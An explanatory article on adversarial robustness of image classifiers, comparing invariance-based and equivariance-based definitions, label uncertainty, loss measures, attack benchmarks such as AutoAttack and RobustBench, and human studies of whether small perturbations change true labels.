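# Adversarial robustness defined by invariance and by equivariance

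## Adversarial examples, label distributions and measures of robustness

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone changes its inputs slightly to cause mistakes. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a well-known demonstration in which a network classifies a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a faint pattern of noise is added. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example.

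"Gibbon" is clearly the wrong answer, but it is harder to say what a robust classifier should do instead. The usual requirement is invariance, which means that the prediction should stay the same everywhere in a small neighbourhood of the image. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proposed local equivariance, which means that the prediction should change with the correct answer within that neighbourhood. They suspect that the usual requirement is one reason why robust models make more mistakes on ordinary images. The two requirements differ only if the correct answer can change by degrees, so the first step is to define the correct answer at an image.

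### What a classifier has to match

In this literature, a classifier is a function that takes an input x and returns a probability for every possible label y. It is usually written $p_\theta(y|x)$, where θ stands for the parameters that training adjusts. For example, CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has ten labels, such as airplane and cat, so a classifier returns ten probabilities that sum to 1. The goal of training is for $p_\theta(y|x)$ to match the true label distribution $p_d(y|x)$, the probability of each label given x in the process that generates the data.

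The true label of an image can be a probability distribution, even though the animal in front of the camera was either a cat or a dog. A CIFAR-10 image measures only 32 by 32 pixels. At that size, a cat facing the camera can shrink to two ears and a brown patch, and a dog could have left nearly the same pixels. Suppose that 60% of the photographs that would shrink to this image show cats and 40% show dogs. The true label distribution at the image is then 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog, and studying the pixels further cannot make the label more certain.

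Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, tried to measure such distributions. They asked 2,571 people to sort CIFAR-10 test images into the ten categories and collected 511,400 judgments, about 51 for each of the 10,000 images. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution makes people disagree. With sharp pictures and distinct categories, people make too few errors for a few dozen answers to be informative. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, gives the share of people who chose each label, which they treat as an estimate of $p_d(y|x)$. The estimate is rough because the standard error with 51 answers is about seven percentage points on a 60/40 image, and some of the disagreement presumably comes from haste rather than the image.

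Images as ambiguous as the cat above are uncommon. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) scored every CIFAR-10 test image as 1 minus the probability of its assigned label plus the probability of the most likely other label. The score is 0 when everyone agrees with the assigned label and 1 when another label is just as likely. The 60/40 cat would score 0.8. More than 80% of the images score below 0.1, and only around 2% score above 0.7. These figures cover only unaltered photographs, so they don't show how the label distribution changes for nearby altered images, where the two definitions of robustness disagree.

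In practice, two simpler objects often replace the full distribution. The hard label is the most probable label at an input, here "cat". The one-hot label is what a dataset stores for the image, with a 1 for one label and a 0 for the other nine. The two usually agree, but if the animal in the photograph was a dog and the dataset's compilers knew it, the stored label is "dog" while the hard label at those pixels is still "cat".

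If an image has a 60% probability of being labelled "cat", storing only the label "cat" discards the other 40%. Whether training can recover it depends on how the labels were chosen. If each label is a random draw from $p_d(y|x)$, as Pang and colleagues assume, then about 60% of a large set of similar images will be labelled "cat", and a model fitted to all of them can learn the proportion. If each label is instead the majority choice, all of those images will be labelled "cat", and the model cannot learn the proportion from them. Peterson and colleagues point out that majority labels represent the distribution faithfully only where every other label has probability zero.

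### Three ways to score a prediction

Training requires a measure of how far a predicted distribution Q is from a target distribution P. Three such measures recur in the debate. The examples here use the cat image's label distribution, P = (0.6, 0.4), as the target and an overconfident prediction, Q = (0.9, 0.1). All logarithms are natural.

Cross-entropy is the usual training loss:

$$H(P,Q) = -\sum_y P(y)\log Q(y)$$

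Here it comes to −0.6 log 0.9 − 0.4 log 0.1 ≈ 0.984. A perfect prediction, Q = P, would still score 0.673, because that much uncertainty (the entropy of P) belongs to the image itself. Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, subtracts this unavoidable part:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

For the example, the KL divergence is 0.984 − 0.673 ≈ 0.311, and it is zero exactly when Q equals P. Since the entropy of P does not depend on the model, minimising cross-entropy and minimising KL divergence give the same model. Pang and colleagues use the average KL divergence over inputs as their "standard error", which is minimised by the model with $p_\theta(y|x) = p_d(y|x)$.

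Squared error adds up the squared differences between the probabilities:

$$\|P-Q\|_2^2 = \sum_y \left(P(y)-Q(y)\right)^2$$

The squared error is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Squared error and KL divergence differ greatly for extreme predictions. If the model moved to 0.999 for cat and 0.001 for dog, KL divergence would be about 2.09, and it would grow without limit as the probability of dog approached zero. Squared error would be only 0.32 and can never exceed 2.

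KL divergence also depends on the order of its arguments. Swapping P and Q in the original example changes it from 0.311 to 0.226. It also violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour, so it is not a distance in the mathematical sense. Squared error violates the triangle inequality too, but its square root, the Euclidean distance, satisfies it. The method Pang and colleagues use to optimise their definition relies on that inequality.

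The choice of target matters at least as much as the choice of formula. Against the one-hot label "cat", the overconfident prediction has a lower (better) cross-entropy than the exactly correct 60/40 prediction, 0.105 compared with 0.511. Against the true distribution, the correct prediction scores better, with 0.673 compared with 0.984 for the overconfident one.

### The set of permitted changes

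An attacker with no limits could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon, and "gibbon" would then be the right answer. Any measure of robustness therefore needs a perturbation set, B(x): the set of altered inputs that an attacker may substitute for x. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and the usual set is

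$$B(x) = \{x' \in [0,1]^{3072} : \|x'-x\|_p \le \epsilon\}$$

The budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a norm $\|\cdot\|_p$. The two most common norms are $\ell_\infty$, the largest change to any single number, and $\ell_2$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the most common setting for CIFAR-10, means that no colour value may move by more than 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. However, an attack can make coordinated changes to all 3,072 values at once. If every value moved by the full 8 steps, the $\ell_2$ size of the change would be about 1.74, more than three times the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. That $\ell_2$ budget would allow a single colour value to move by 127 steps, which the $\ell_\infty$ budget forbids, but it allows only about 2.3 steps per value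 if the change is spread evenly.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and how to estimate them

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images for which the model's most probable label matches the stored label. Robust accuracy is the share of test images x for which the two labels match at every point of B(x). Because B(x) contains x, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard for these norm-based sets even with a single-layer network. Researchers instead run an attack, which searches B(x) for a point that the model misclassifies. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which computes how the loss responds to each colour value, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, cuts back any change that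 exceeds the budget, and repeats. Finding a misclassified point proves that the model fails on that image, but an attack can miss points that a better one might find, so the measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the real figure.

Weak attacks have made many defences look more robust than they are. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks into AutoAttack to make this error less likely. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes. One raises the cross-entropy, and the other raises a loss that does not change when the model's raw scores are all multiplied by the same positive number. The third attack searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, which helps against defences that merely make gradients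 uninformative. Each attack runs on the images that the previous ones failed to break, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all four. The settings are the same for every model, so a defence's inventors cannot tune the test to favour it.

RobustBench is the public leaderboard built on this test. It fixes the budgets at 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$ on CIFAR-10 and the hundred-label CIFAR-100, and at 4/255 for $\ell_\infty$ on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. It excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random components and models that solve an optimisation problem for each prediction, because Croce and colleagues found that these designs mostly obstruct attacks without adding much robustness. It also accepts results from outside attacks designed for a particular defence, and lists those that lower the defence's score. *Neither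 Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the leaderboard's standard tool.

An early version of the RobustBench leaderboard, from about late 2020, shows why a common test was needed. It lists ClusTR, a published defence, with 91.03% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 0.00% robust accuracy, no better under attack than a network with no defence.

### The gap between the two accuracies

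That undefended network had a clean accuracy of 94.78%. The model of Madry and colleagues, who in 2018 established training on attacked images as the main defence, had a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04%. Its accuracy was 44 points higher under attack and nearly 8 points lower on unaltered images, although the two networks also differed somewhat in size. Researchers call this pattern the trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

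In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the clean accuracy of all 186 robust models then on the leaderboard, which date from 2018 to 2024, with published figures for ordinarily trained models. His fairest comparison covers the 90 robust models for which he found a figure for exactly the same architecture.

| Benchmark and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean clean-accuracy gap, same architecture (models compared) |
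|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.92 points (41) |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −4.04 points (9) |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −13.96 points (10) |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 points (30) |

ImageNet is the only dataset in this comparison on which any robust model beats its ordinary counterpart, and the largest margin is 0.39 points. Robustness may reduce accuracy somewhat more than the table suggests, because many robust models train on extra data, which raises both clean and robust accuracy, and because Bunzel took the ImageNet figures for ordinary models from an older training recipe although a better one existed.

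The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is not fixed, however, because larger networks and more data have raised both. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%, both well above those of the model of Madry and colleagues. The best ordinary classifier, at 99.5%, is still about 6 points more accurate on unaltered images. The leaderboard therefore shows that robust models, as people now train them, lose some clean accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the loss comes from the problem itself, a shortage of data or the definition of robustness that the training enforces.

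### Which label, and over which inputs

A definition of robustness must specify which label to use when judging a perturbed input. The leaderboard uses the stored label of the original image. Zhang and Evans use the correct label of the perturbed image, and remark that the two conventions agree as long as small perturbations preserve the label. That condition is easier to meet for hard labels than for distributions. Suppose a slight change to the cat image moves its true distribution from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.55 and 0.45. A classifier that still returns 0.6 and 0.4 has a KL divergence of zero from the original image's distribution and about 0.005 from the altered image's distribution. The hard label is "cat" for both images, so robust accuracy is the same under either convention, even though a training loss would push the model towards different predictions under each.

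The definition must also specify B(x), the set of inputs over which the requirement holds. Croce and colleagues explain that the customary perturbation budgets are meant to be small enough to preserve the true label. This may not hold for every image. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates, from a small study with human participants, that about 10% of CIFAR-10 images attacked at the standard budget of 8/255 no longer fit their original label. The choice of B(x) depends in part on which label counts as correct. If it is the original label, B(x) has to stay close around x, or a model will have to give wrong answers to satisfy the definition. If the standard is instead the true label distribution at each perturbed point, B(x) could in principle be any set, as Pang and colleagues observe.

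## Robustness as a prediction that stays the same

Definitions that require a prediction to stay the same differ in what they compare it with. Some compare the prediction at an altered input with the model's prediction at the original input, and others compare it with the correct label of the original input. A model that gives the same wrong label to the original input and every altered version of it satisfies the first kind of definition but not the second.

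### The smallest change that flips the prediction

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For an image x and a chosen label l, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the network classify x + r as l while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it. For every network and every image they tried, they found a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original.

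Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, dropped the chosen label. Writing $\hat y(x)$ for the model's most probable label at x, they define the robustness of a classifier at x as

$$\Delta(x) = \min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat y(x+r) \neq \hat y(x)$$

For a linear classifier that classifies x by the sign of $w \cdot x + b$, this is the distance from x to the boundary, $|w \cdot x + b| / \|w\|_2$. Neural networks have no such formula. The DeepFool algorithm replaces the network with a linear approximation at the current point, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. It can miss the nearest boundary point, so it may overestimate the distance.

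This definition does not use the correct label, so a more accurate network can be either more or less robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found both cases. Of their two CIFAR-10 networks, the one with a test error of 22.6% needed an average change of about 3.0% of the image's norm to alter its prediction, while the one with a test error of 11.5% needed only 2.3%. The less accurate network was therefore more robust. On handwritten digits, the more accurate of two networks was also the more robust.

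Pang and colleagues also object that this distance takes too much computation to use in training. Researchers use it often when studying attacks, but much less when studying defences.

### Constancy without a correct answer

If the distance Δ(x) is larger than a fixed budget ε, the prediction is constant throughout the $\ell_2$ ball of radius ε around x. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, call the share of inputs that fail such a condition the prediction-change risk.

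Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, apply the same idea to whole distributions. They measure how far the model's output can move within the ball:

$$\max_{\|r\|_2 \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta(y|x) \,\|\, p_\theta(y|x+r)\right)$$

Their training method penalises this quantity and separately trains the model to fit the available labels. The penalty needs no labels, so the method can also learn from unlabelled images.

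Constancy is only useful alongside a requirement that predictions be correct. A classifier that answers "cat" for every image has a prediction-change risk of zero at any budget. The CIFAR-10 test set has equally many images of each of its ten labels, so this classifier is wrong on 90% of the images. Miyato and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in their experiments, where networks scored almost perfectly on constancy before training because an untrained network returns nearly equal probabilities for every input. They also warn that a model can score well by smoothing its outputs globally, but that this reduces accuracy.

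*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) counts a classifier as failing on a labelled input (x, y) if any point near x receives a label other than y. It separates the two ways this can happen: the classifier is already wrong at x, or its prediction changes somewhere nearby. The always-"cat" classifier's prediction never changes, but it is wrong on 90% of CIFAR-10.

### The standard robust error

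Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the combined requirement as a single training goal. Ordinary training minimises the average loss L over labelled examples. They let an attacker move each input first:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in B(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

The attacker changes x to x', but the correct label is still y, the label of x. The standard robust error compares the prediction on x' with y. With 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this error is the share of inputs on which some permitted change produces a wrong answer. Robust accuracy is 1 minus that share.

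The learning theory paper *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) calls this requirement "constant-in-the-ball" robustness and describes it as the most widely used notion in the literature. The name can be confusing, because the classifier that always answers "cat" is constant in every ball but does not satisfy the requirement. The constant answer also has to match the label at the centre.

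The 0-1 form also depends on how the centre is labelled. Pang and colleagues use the hard label, so a classifier that answers "cat" everywhere around the 60/40 cat image makes no error there. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, treat the label as a random draw, so the same classifier is wrong 40% of the time and no classifier can do better. They argue that this unavoidable error grows when one blurs the data over the perturbation set, and they estimate from it that no method can prove more than 67.49% of CIFAR-10 predictions both correct and robust. The best proven figure they cite is 62.84%. Their ceiling may be too low, since the most robust model in Bunzel's survey reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. The figures do not strictly contradict each other, because attacks can overstate robustness, but the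 attacks would have to be missing many failures for the ceiling to hold.

### From hard labels to whole distributions

Gradient-based training cannot use the 0-1 form directly, because a small adjustment to the model usually leaves the number of errors unchanged and so gives no direction for improvement. Researchers substitute a smooth loss. Pang and colleagues write the standard robust error with KL divergence:

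$$R_{\text{Madry}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{p_d(x)}\left[\max_{x' \in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\left(p_d(y|x) \,\|\, p_\theta(y|x')\right)\right]$$

They argue that this substitution both smooths the requirement and changes it. The 0-1 form requires hard-label invariance, which means that the model's most probable label at every point of B(x) must be the most probable label at x. The KL form requires distributional invariance, which means that the model must return the entire label distribution of x at every point of B(x).

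If the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 at x and 0.6 at a nearby x', a model that returns exactly these values gives the right hard label at both points, but the KL form still penalises its correct prediction at x'. Pang and colleagues consider hard-label invariance a reasonable assumption and distributional invariance an overcorrection towards smoothness.

### Two inputs with different label distributions

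The smallest possible example has two equally likely inputs, a and b. Each lies in the other's perturbation set, so B(a) = B(b) = {a, b}. The true probability of label 1, say "cat", is 0.9 at a and 0.6 at b.

The first model returns the true distribution at both inputs. When the original input is a, the target is 0.9. The model's loss is zero at a, but the attacker can move the input to b, where the model returns 0.6 and the KL divergence is 0.226. When the original input is b, the target is 0.6, and the attacker moves the input to a, where the model returns 0.9 and the divergence is 0.311. The standard robust error of the true distribution is the average, (0.226 + 0.311)/2 = 0.269.

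A model that returns the same probability at both inputs gives the attacker nothing to gain by moving. Three such models all score better than the truth:

| Probability of label 1 at a and b | Worst loss when the original is a | Worst loss when the original is b | Standard robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (true distribution) | 0.226 | 0.311 | 0.269 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0 | 0.311 | 0.156 |
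| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.226 | 0 | 0.113 |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.072 | 0.054 | 0.063 |

No model does better than 0.75 at both inputs. To prove it, let a model return probability s at a and t at b, and write k(p, q) for the KL divergence between two-label distributions that give label 1 the probabilities p and q. The worst loss over a set is at least the loss at any one point of the set. Choosing the point a for both originals gives

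$$R_{\text{Madry}} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}k(0.9, s) + \tfrac{1}{2}k(0.6, s) = -0.75\log s - 0.25\log(1-s) - 0.499$$

The 0.75 is the average of 0.9 and 0.6, and 0.499 is the average entropy of the two true distributions. The right-hand side is convex in s, and its derivative, −0.75/s + 0.25/(1 − s), is zero only at s = 0.75, where the bound has its minimum of 0.063. The model that returns 0.75 at both inputs attains this value, so it is a minimiser. Using b instead of a gives the same bound with t in place of s, so any minimiser must also have t = 0.75, and the minimiser is unique.

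The KL form differs slightly from the formula of Mądry and colleagues, and the result might come from that difference. In the original formula, the attacker knows which label came up and can choose a different x' for each label. In the KL form, the attacker must choose one x' for the whole distribution. The worst point may differ between labels, and the two forms give different values. Pang and colleagues don't account for this when they treat the two as the same objective, arguing that gradient-based training can exchange the gradient and the sum over labels.

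In this example, however, the minimiser is the same. With cross-entropy as the loss, the original formula becomes

$$-0.75\log\min(s,t) - 0.25\log(1-\max(s,t))$$

Raising the smaller probability lowers the first term, and reducing the larger one lowers the second. The best model therefore has s = t, and the calculation above again gives 0.75. The true distribution scores 0.959 and the constant model 0.562. Subtracting the average entropy of 0.499 leaves 0.460 and 0.063, so the original formula penalises the true distribution even more than the KL form does.

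### The truth is not optimally robust

Pang and colleagues call this result a paradox because supervised learning treats the true label distribution as the ideal model, yet under the standard robust error that distribution is not optimally robust with respect to itself. They therefore suspect that the definition contributes to the trade-off. Their replacement, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), removes the mismatch by comparing each prediction with the true distribution at the perturbed point.

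The paradox requires the label distribution to vary within B(x). If a and b both had a true probability of 0.9, the true distribution would have a standard robust error of zero. The example also does not explain lost accuracy, because every model in the table predicts "cat" at both inputs, which is the correct hard label. The constant model's only error is that its probability is too low at a and too high at b.

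The conflict extends to the 0-1 form when the hard label changes within B(x). Diochnos and colleagues study strings of random bits in which the correct answer is "yes" only if certain bits are all 1. If there are three such bits and the attacker may flip one bit, a classifier that has learned the rule perfectly still has a standard robust error of 50%. One flip can change its answer if all three bits are 1 (probability 1/8) or exactly one of them is 0 (probability 3/8). But the correct answer changes too, so the classifier is also right on every altered string.

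This definition can also lead to the opposite error, making an inaccurate classifier look robust. A classifier that wrongly checks 40 bits when only three matter will usually answer "no", and an attacker must flip about 20 bits on average to change that answer. Yet Diochnos and colleagues prove that, whenever the learned rule is wrong, an attacker can reach an input that the classifier gets wrong with at most one more flip than the number of bits in the shorter rule, which here means four flips. They therefore prefer to compare the prediction at x' with the correct label at x', which learning theorists call "exact-in-the-ball" robustness. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) describes the two notions as in some respects contradictory. For the three-bit rule, for example, the perfect classifier has a 50% error if robustness means an unchanged prediction, but no error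 under the exact-in-the-ball definition.

### The case for the standard definition

The main practical advantage of the standard robust error is that it needs only the label of the original input, which a dataset supplies. Exact-in-the-ball robustness needs the correct answer at every point of B(x), and nobody has labelled those points. Diochnos and colleagues accept that the other definitions can serve as approximations when the correct answer at x' is unavailable.

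The definition also fits into supervised learning with little change. If B(x) contains only x, the formula of Mądry and colleagues reduces to the ordinary average loss. Otherwise, the inner maximum describes an attack and the outer minimum describes training against it, so researchers can improve either part separately.

Mądry and colleagues emphasize security most. If the loss is small at every point of B(x), no permitted attack succeeds. For cross-entropy, this can be made exact, because a model that misclassifies an input gives the input's label a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss is at least log 2, about 0.693. The share of inputs that an attacker can cause the model to misclassify is therefore at most the average worst-case loss divided by 0.693, and an average of 0.069 would guarantee at least 90% robust accuracy. In practice the guarantee is weaker, because PGD can miss the highest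 loss. Uncertain labels weaken it further. In the two-input example, the average worst-case cross-entropy can't fall below 0.562, which guarantees a robust accuracy of only 19%, although answering "cat" everywhere is correct for 75% of randomly drawn labels.

The paradox disappears if the classifier has to recover the original label of an altered input, which Diochnos and colleagues call a "corrupted instance". The classifier then sees b but has to judge the image that the attacker started from. If the attacker's choice gives no information about the original, a and b remain equally likely, and the probability of "cat" is (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75, so the constant model is exactly right. Someone who wants to know what a tampered road sign originally showed has reason to want this answer. But if the goal is calibrated probabilities for the image in front of the model, the centre's label distribution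 is the right target only where it stays the same throughout B(x).

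## Whether the true label stays the same near an image

The standard robust error assumes that the right answer does not change within B(x). The assumption can fail because the hard label changes, or because only the label probabilities change.

Experiments cannot directly test either kind of change. They measure what people see in an altered image, which is only evidence about the true label. The true label distribution depends on the process that generates the data, and cameras almost never produce adversarial examples.

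### Changed images with unchanged predictions

An ordinary adversarial example changes the network's prediction but not the image's true label. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) described the opposite failure in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. An invariance-based adversarial example is an image altered so that its true label changes but the network's output does not. They set no limit on how much the image could be altered.

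To produce such images, they built a network that can also run backwards. Its last layer holds as many numbers as the input image. For ImageNet, 1,000 of these numbers are the scores that decide the label, and the rest play no part in the decision. They combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to get the corresponding image. It looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same scores as the first. A gradient-based search found similar images for an ordinary network, so the failure is not limited to reversible networks.

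Because these changes can be of any size, they don't show whether the true label stays the same inside B(x). In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) restricted the changes to a norm budget and argued that training for robustness can make the failure worse. One of their examples is a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white, with a threshold of 0.5. Most small changes then have no effect, so the classifier is very robust in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. But the rounding would also erase an extra stroke drawn in a grey of 0.49, which people would see.

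### Handwritten digits

An overlapping team turned this argument into a larger experiment. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write f(x) for the model's label and O(x) for the label that people would give. For an image x that the model classifies correctly, an invariance-based adversarial example x* satisfies

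$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad O(x^*) \neq O(x), \qquad \|x^*-x\| \le \epsilon$$

and must still look like a member of some class. They used MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, because it was then the only dataset on which models could withstand large changes. Their $\ell_\infty$ budgets were 0.3 and 0.4 on the 0-to-1 scale, and 0.3 is almost ten times the 8/255 customary for CIFAR-10. They also used the $\ell_0$ norm, which counts how many pixels change.

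The attack does not use the classifier being attacked. It starts from a test digit, say an 8, and collects the training digits with other labels. It rotates these by up to 20 degrees and shifts, shears and resizes them, which should not change what they show, then picks the version closest to the 8, perhaps a 3. The $\ell_\infty$ attack then moves each pixel of the 8 towards the 3 as far as the perturbation limit allows. The $\ell_0$ attack groups the differing pixels into clusters, copies different combinations of clusters into the 8, and uses a generative model to choose the most convincing result. Successful $\ell_0$ images differ from their originals in about 26 of 784 pixels. One author also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

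Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the answers agreed on a new label. People almost never disagreed on unaltered digits. The table gives the results for the automated attacks and includes two of the five robust models they tested. PGD training means training on images attacked with PGD, and Binary-ABS is a defence that reduces pixels to black or white.

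| Attack | Human label changed | Ordinary network agrees with the new label | PGD-trained network ($\ell_\infty$ 0.3) agrees | Binary-ABS agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | 55% | 80% | 56% | 47% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% | 8% |

The hand-made images changed the human label more often, 26% of the time at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4. On every attack, all five robust models matched the human label less often than the ordinary network did.

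Part of this result follows from arithmetic, because a model that keeps its answer throughout B(x) has to disagree with people wherever they change theirs. The clearest case is a model proven to return the original label for every change of up to 0.4 on 87% of test images. It agreed with people on 63% of the automated 0.4 images and 12% of the hand-made ones. Those are exactly the shares of images whose human label stayed the same, since the label changed on 37% and 88%. The proof is valid, but where the human label changed, it guarantees an answer that people consider wrong.

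Models trained against smaller budgets are more informative, because their training does not require their answers to stay constant at 0.3. A network trained at a budget of 0.2 has only 6% robust accuracy against PGD at 0.3, so its protection barely extends beyond its training budget. Yet Tramèr and colleagues found that it was more likely than an ordinary network to miss the label changes at 0.3 and above. Even models trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary network. Training had made these models less sensitive to changes that matter to people without making them robust to other changes of the same size.

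The samples are small, however. The agreement figures at 0.3 come from about 21 images, so the ordinary network's 33% is about seven images. The forty participants gave roughly 2,000 judgments on several hundred altered images, or only a handful per image.

Choosing a better budget would not remove the problem. Tramèr and colleagues define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change that gives x a different human label. If the budget is above ε*(x), a model that is robust within it must mislabel some image, and if the budget is below ε*(x), the model can still fail on larger changes that don't affect the human label. In one ImageNet photograph, an $\ell_2$ change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is hard to see. A distance that always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels would solve this. Tramèr and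 colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task, because it could be used to label a new image by finding the nearest labelled example.

### Features that are too robust

A model with such errors can still score well on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to "overly robust" features, which predict the label in the dataset and survive large perturbations but do not determine what people see. In MNIST, for instance, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 predicts the digit 8 fairly well, and this feature survives $\ell_\infty$ changes of 0.4. MNIST digits are also centred and straightened, so neither the training set nor the test set is likely to contain altered digits for which such features give the wrong label.

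They demonstrate this with an artificial task that has two labels, −1 and +1. A feature $x_1$ equals half the label and defines the right answer. Another feature, $x_2$, is either −1 or +1 and matches the label only 50.5% of the time, so it is nearly useless. Suppose the dataset's compiler discards unusual examples, which raises the match to 99%. A classifier that uses only the sign of $x_2$ will then be right on 99% of the data. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.99 cannot change the classifier's answer, because $x_2$ is 1 away from zero. But changing $x_1$ by just over 0.5 can reverse its sign, and with it the right answer. The classifier's standard robust error is therefore 1%, but the attacker can make it wrong on every input if its answers are judged against the right answer at the altered input.

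If this explanation is correct, training that breaks such shortcuts should help. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits during training and then applied the usual attack. Robustness to large perturbations became harder to learn. The resulting models agreed with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an ordinary network.

### The standard budget on CIFAR-10

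Results for digits at a budget of 0.3 are weak evidence about photographs at the standard budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 to CIFAR-10 images reliably fooled people, but that is about three times the standard budget. Bartoldson and colleagues tested the standard budget after finding signs that robust accuracy would stop improving well short of 100%.

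They carried out 238 training runs and fitted formulas that predict a model's loss under attack from its size and training data. For perfectly realistic synthetic training images, their main formula is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms vanish and only E remains, which they estimate at 0.48. They convert loss to robust accuracy with a straight line fitted to their models, 1.2575 − 0.7496L, which gives about 90%. An alternative formula puts E at 0.52, or about 87%. Both are long extrapolations, since their best model had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. They estimate that reaching human performance would take some 3,000 years of computation on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available.

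To find out what might cause the plateau, they took the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best model. Three team members labelled the attacked images and marked each answer as low or high confidence, then did the same for the originals. GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, labelled the attacked images as a fourth rater. The human raters' average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, and each rater's fell by at least 21%.

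If people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, average human accuracy under attack would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The estimate that roughly 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label comes from this figure, but it also counts mistakes raters made because the original photographs were hard. If the 25% drop is in percentage points, the attack itself accounts for errors on about 6.6% of the test set. By the team's own criterion, an attacked image is valid if two of the four raters, or one confident rater, gave the original label. On this criterion 727 images fail, or 7.3% of the test set, which is close to the 6.6% above.

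For 39% of the invalid images, most human raters chose the same wrong label as the network. These images, which Bartoldson and colleagues call deceptive, make up about 2.8% of the test set. They are the best evidence that an attack within the standard budget can change an image's true hard label. The remaining invalid images show no clear object, which suggests that their label probabilities have spread out rather than moved to another class.

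A study with three raters can show that such images exist, but it cannot measure precisely how common they are. The raters belonged to the research team and knew they were looking at attacked images, which may have made them more careful or more suspicious. Assuming that people would make no mistakes on the other 7,371 images probably overstates human accuracy. But AutoAttack searches for changes that fool the network, so a search for changes that alter people's answers might find label changes near more of the images. No larger replication with independent raters seems to have appeared by October 2026, so the close match between the plateau and human accuracy could be a coincidence.

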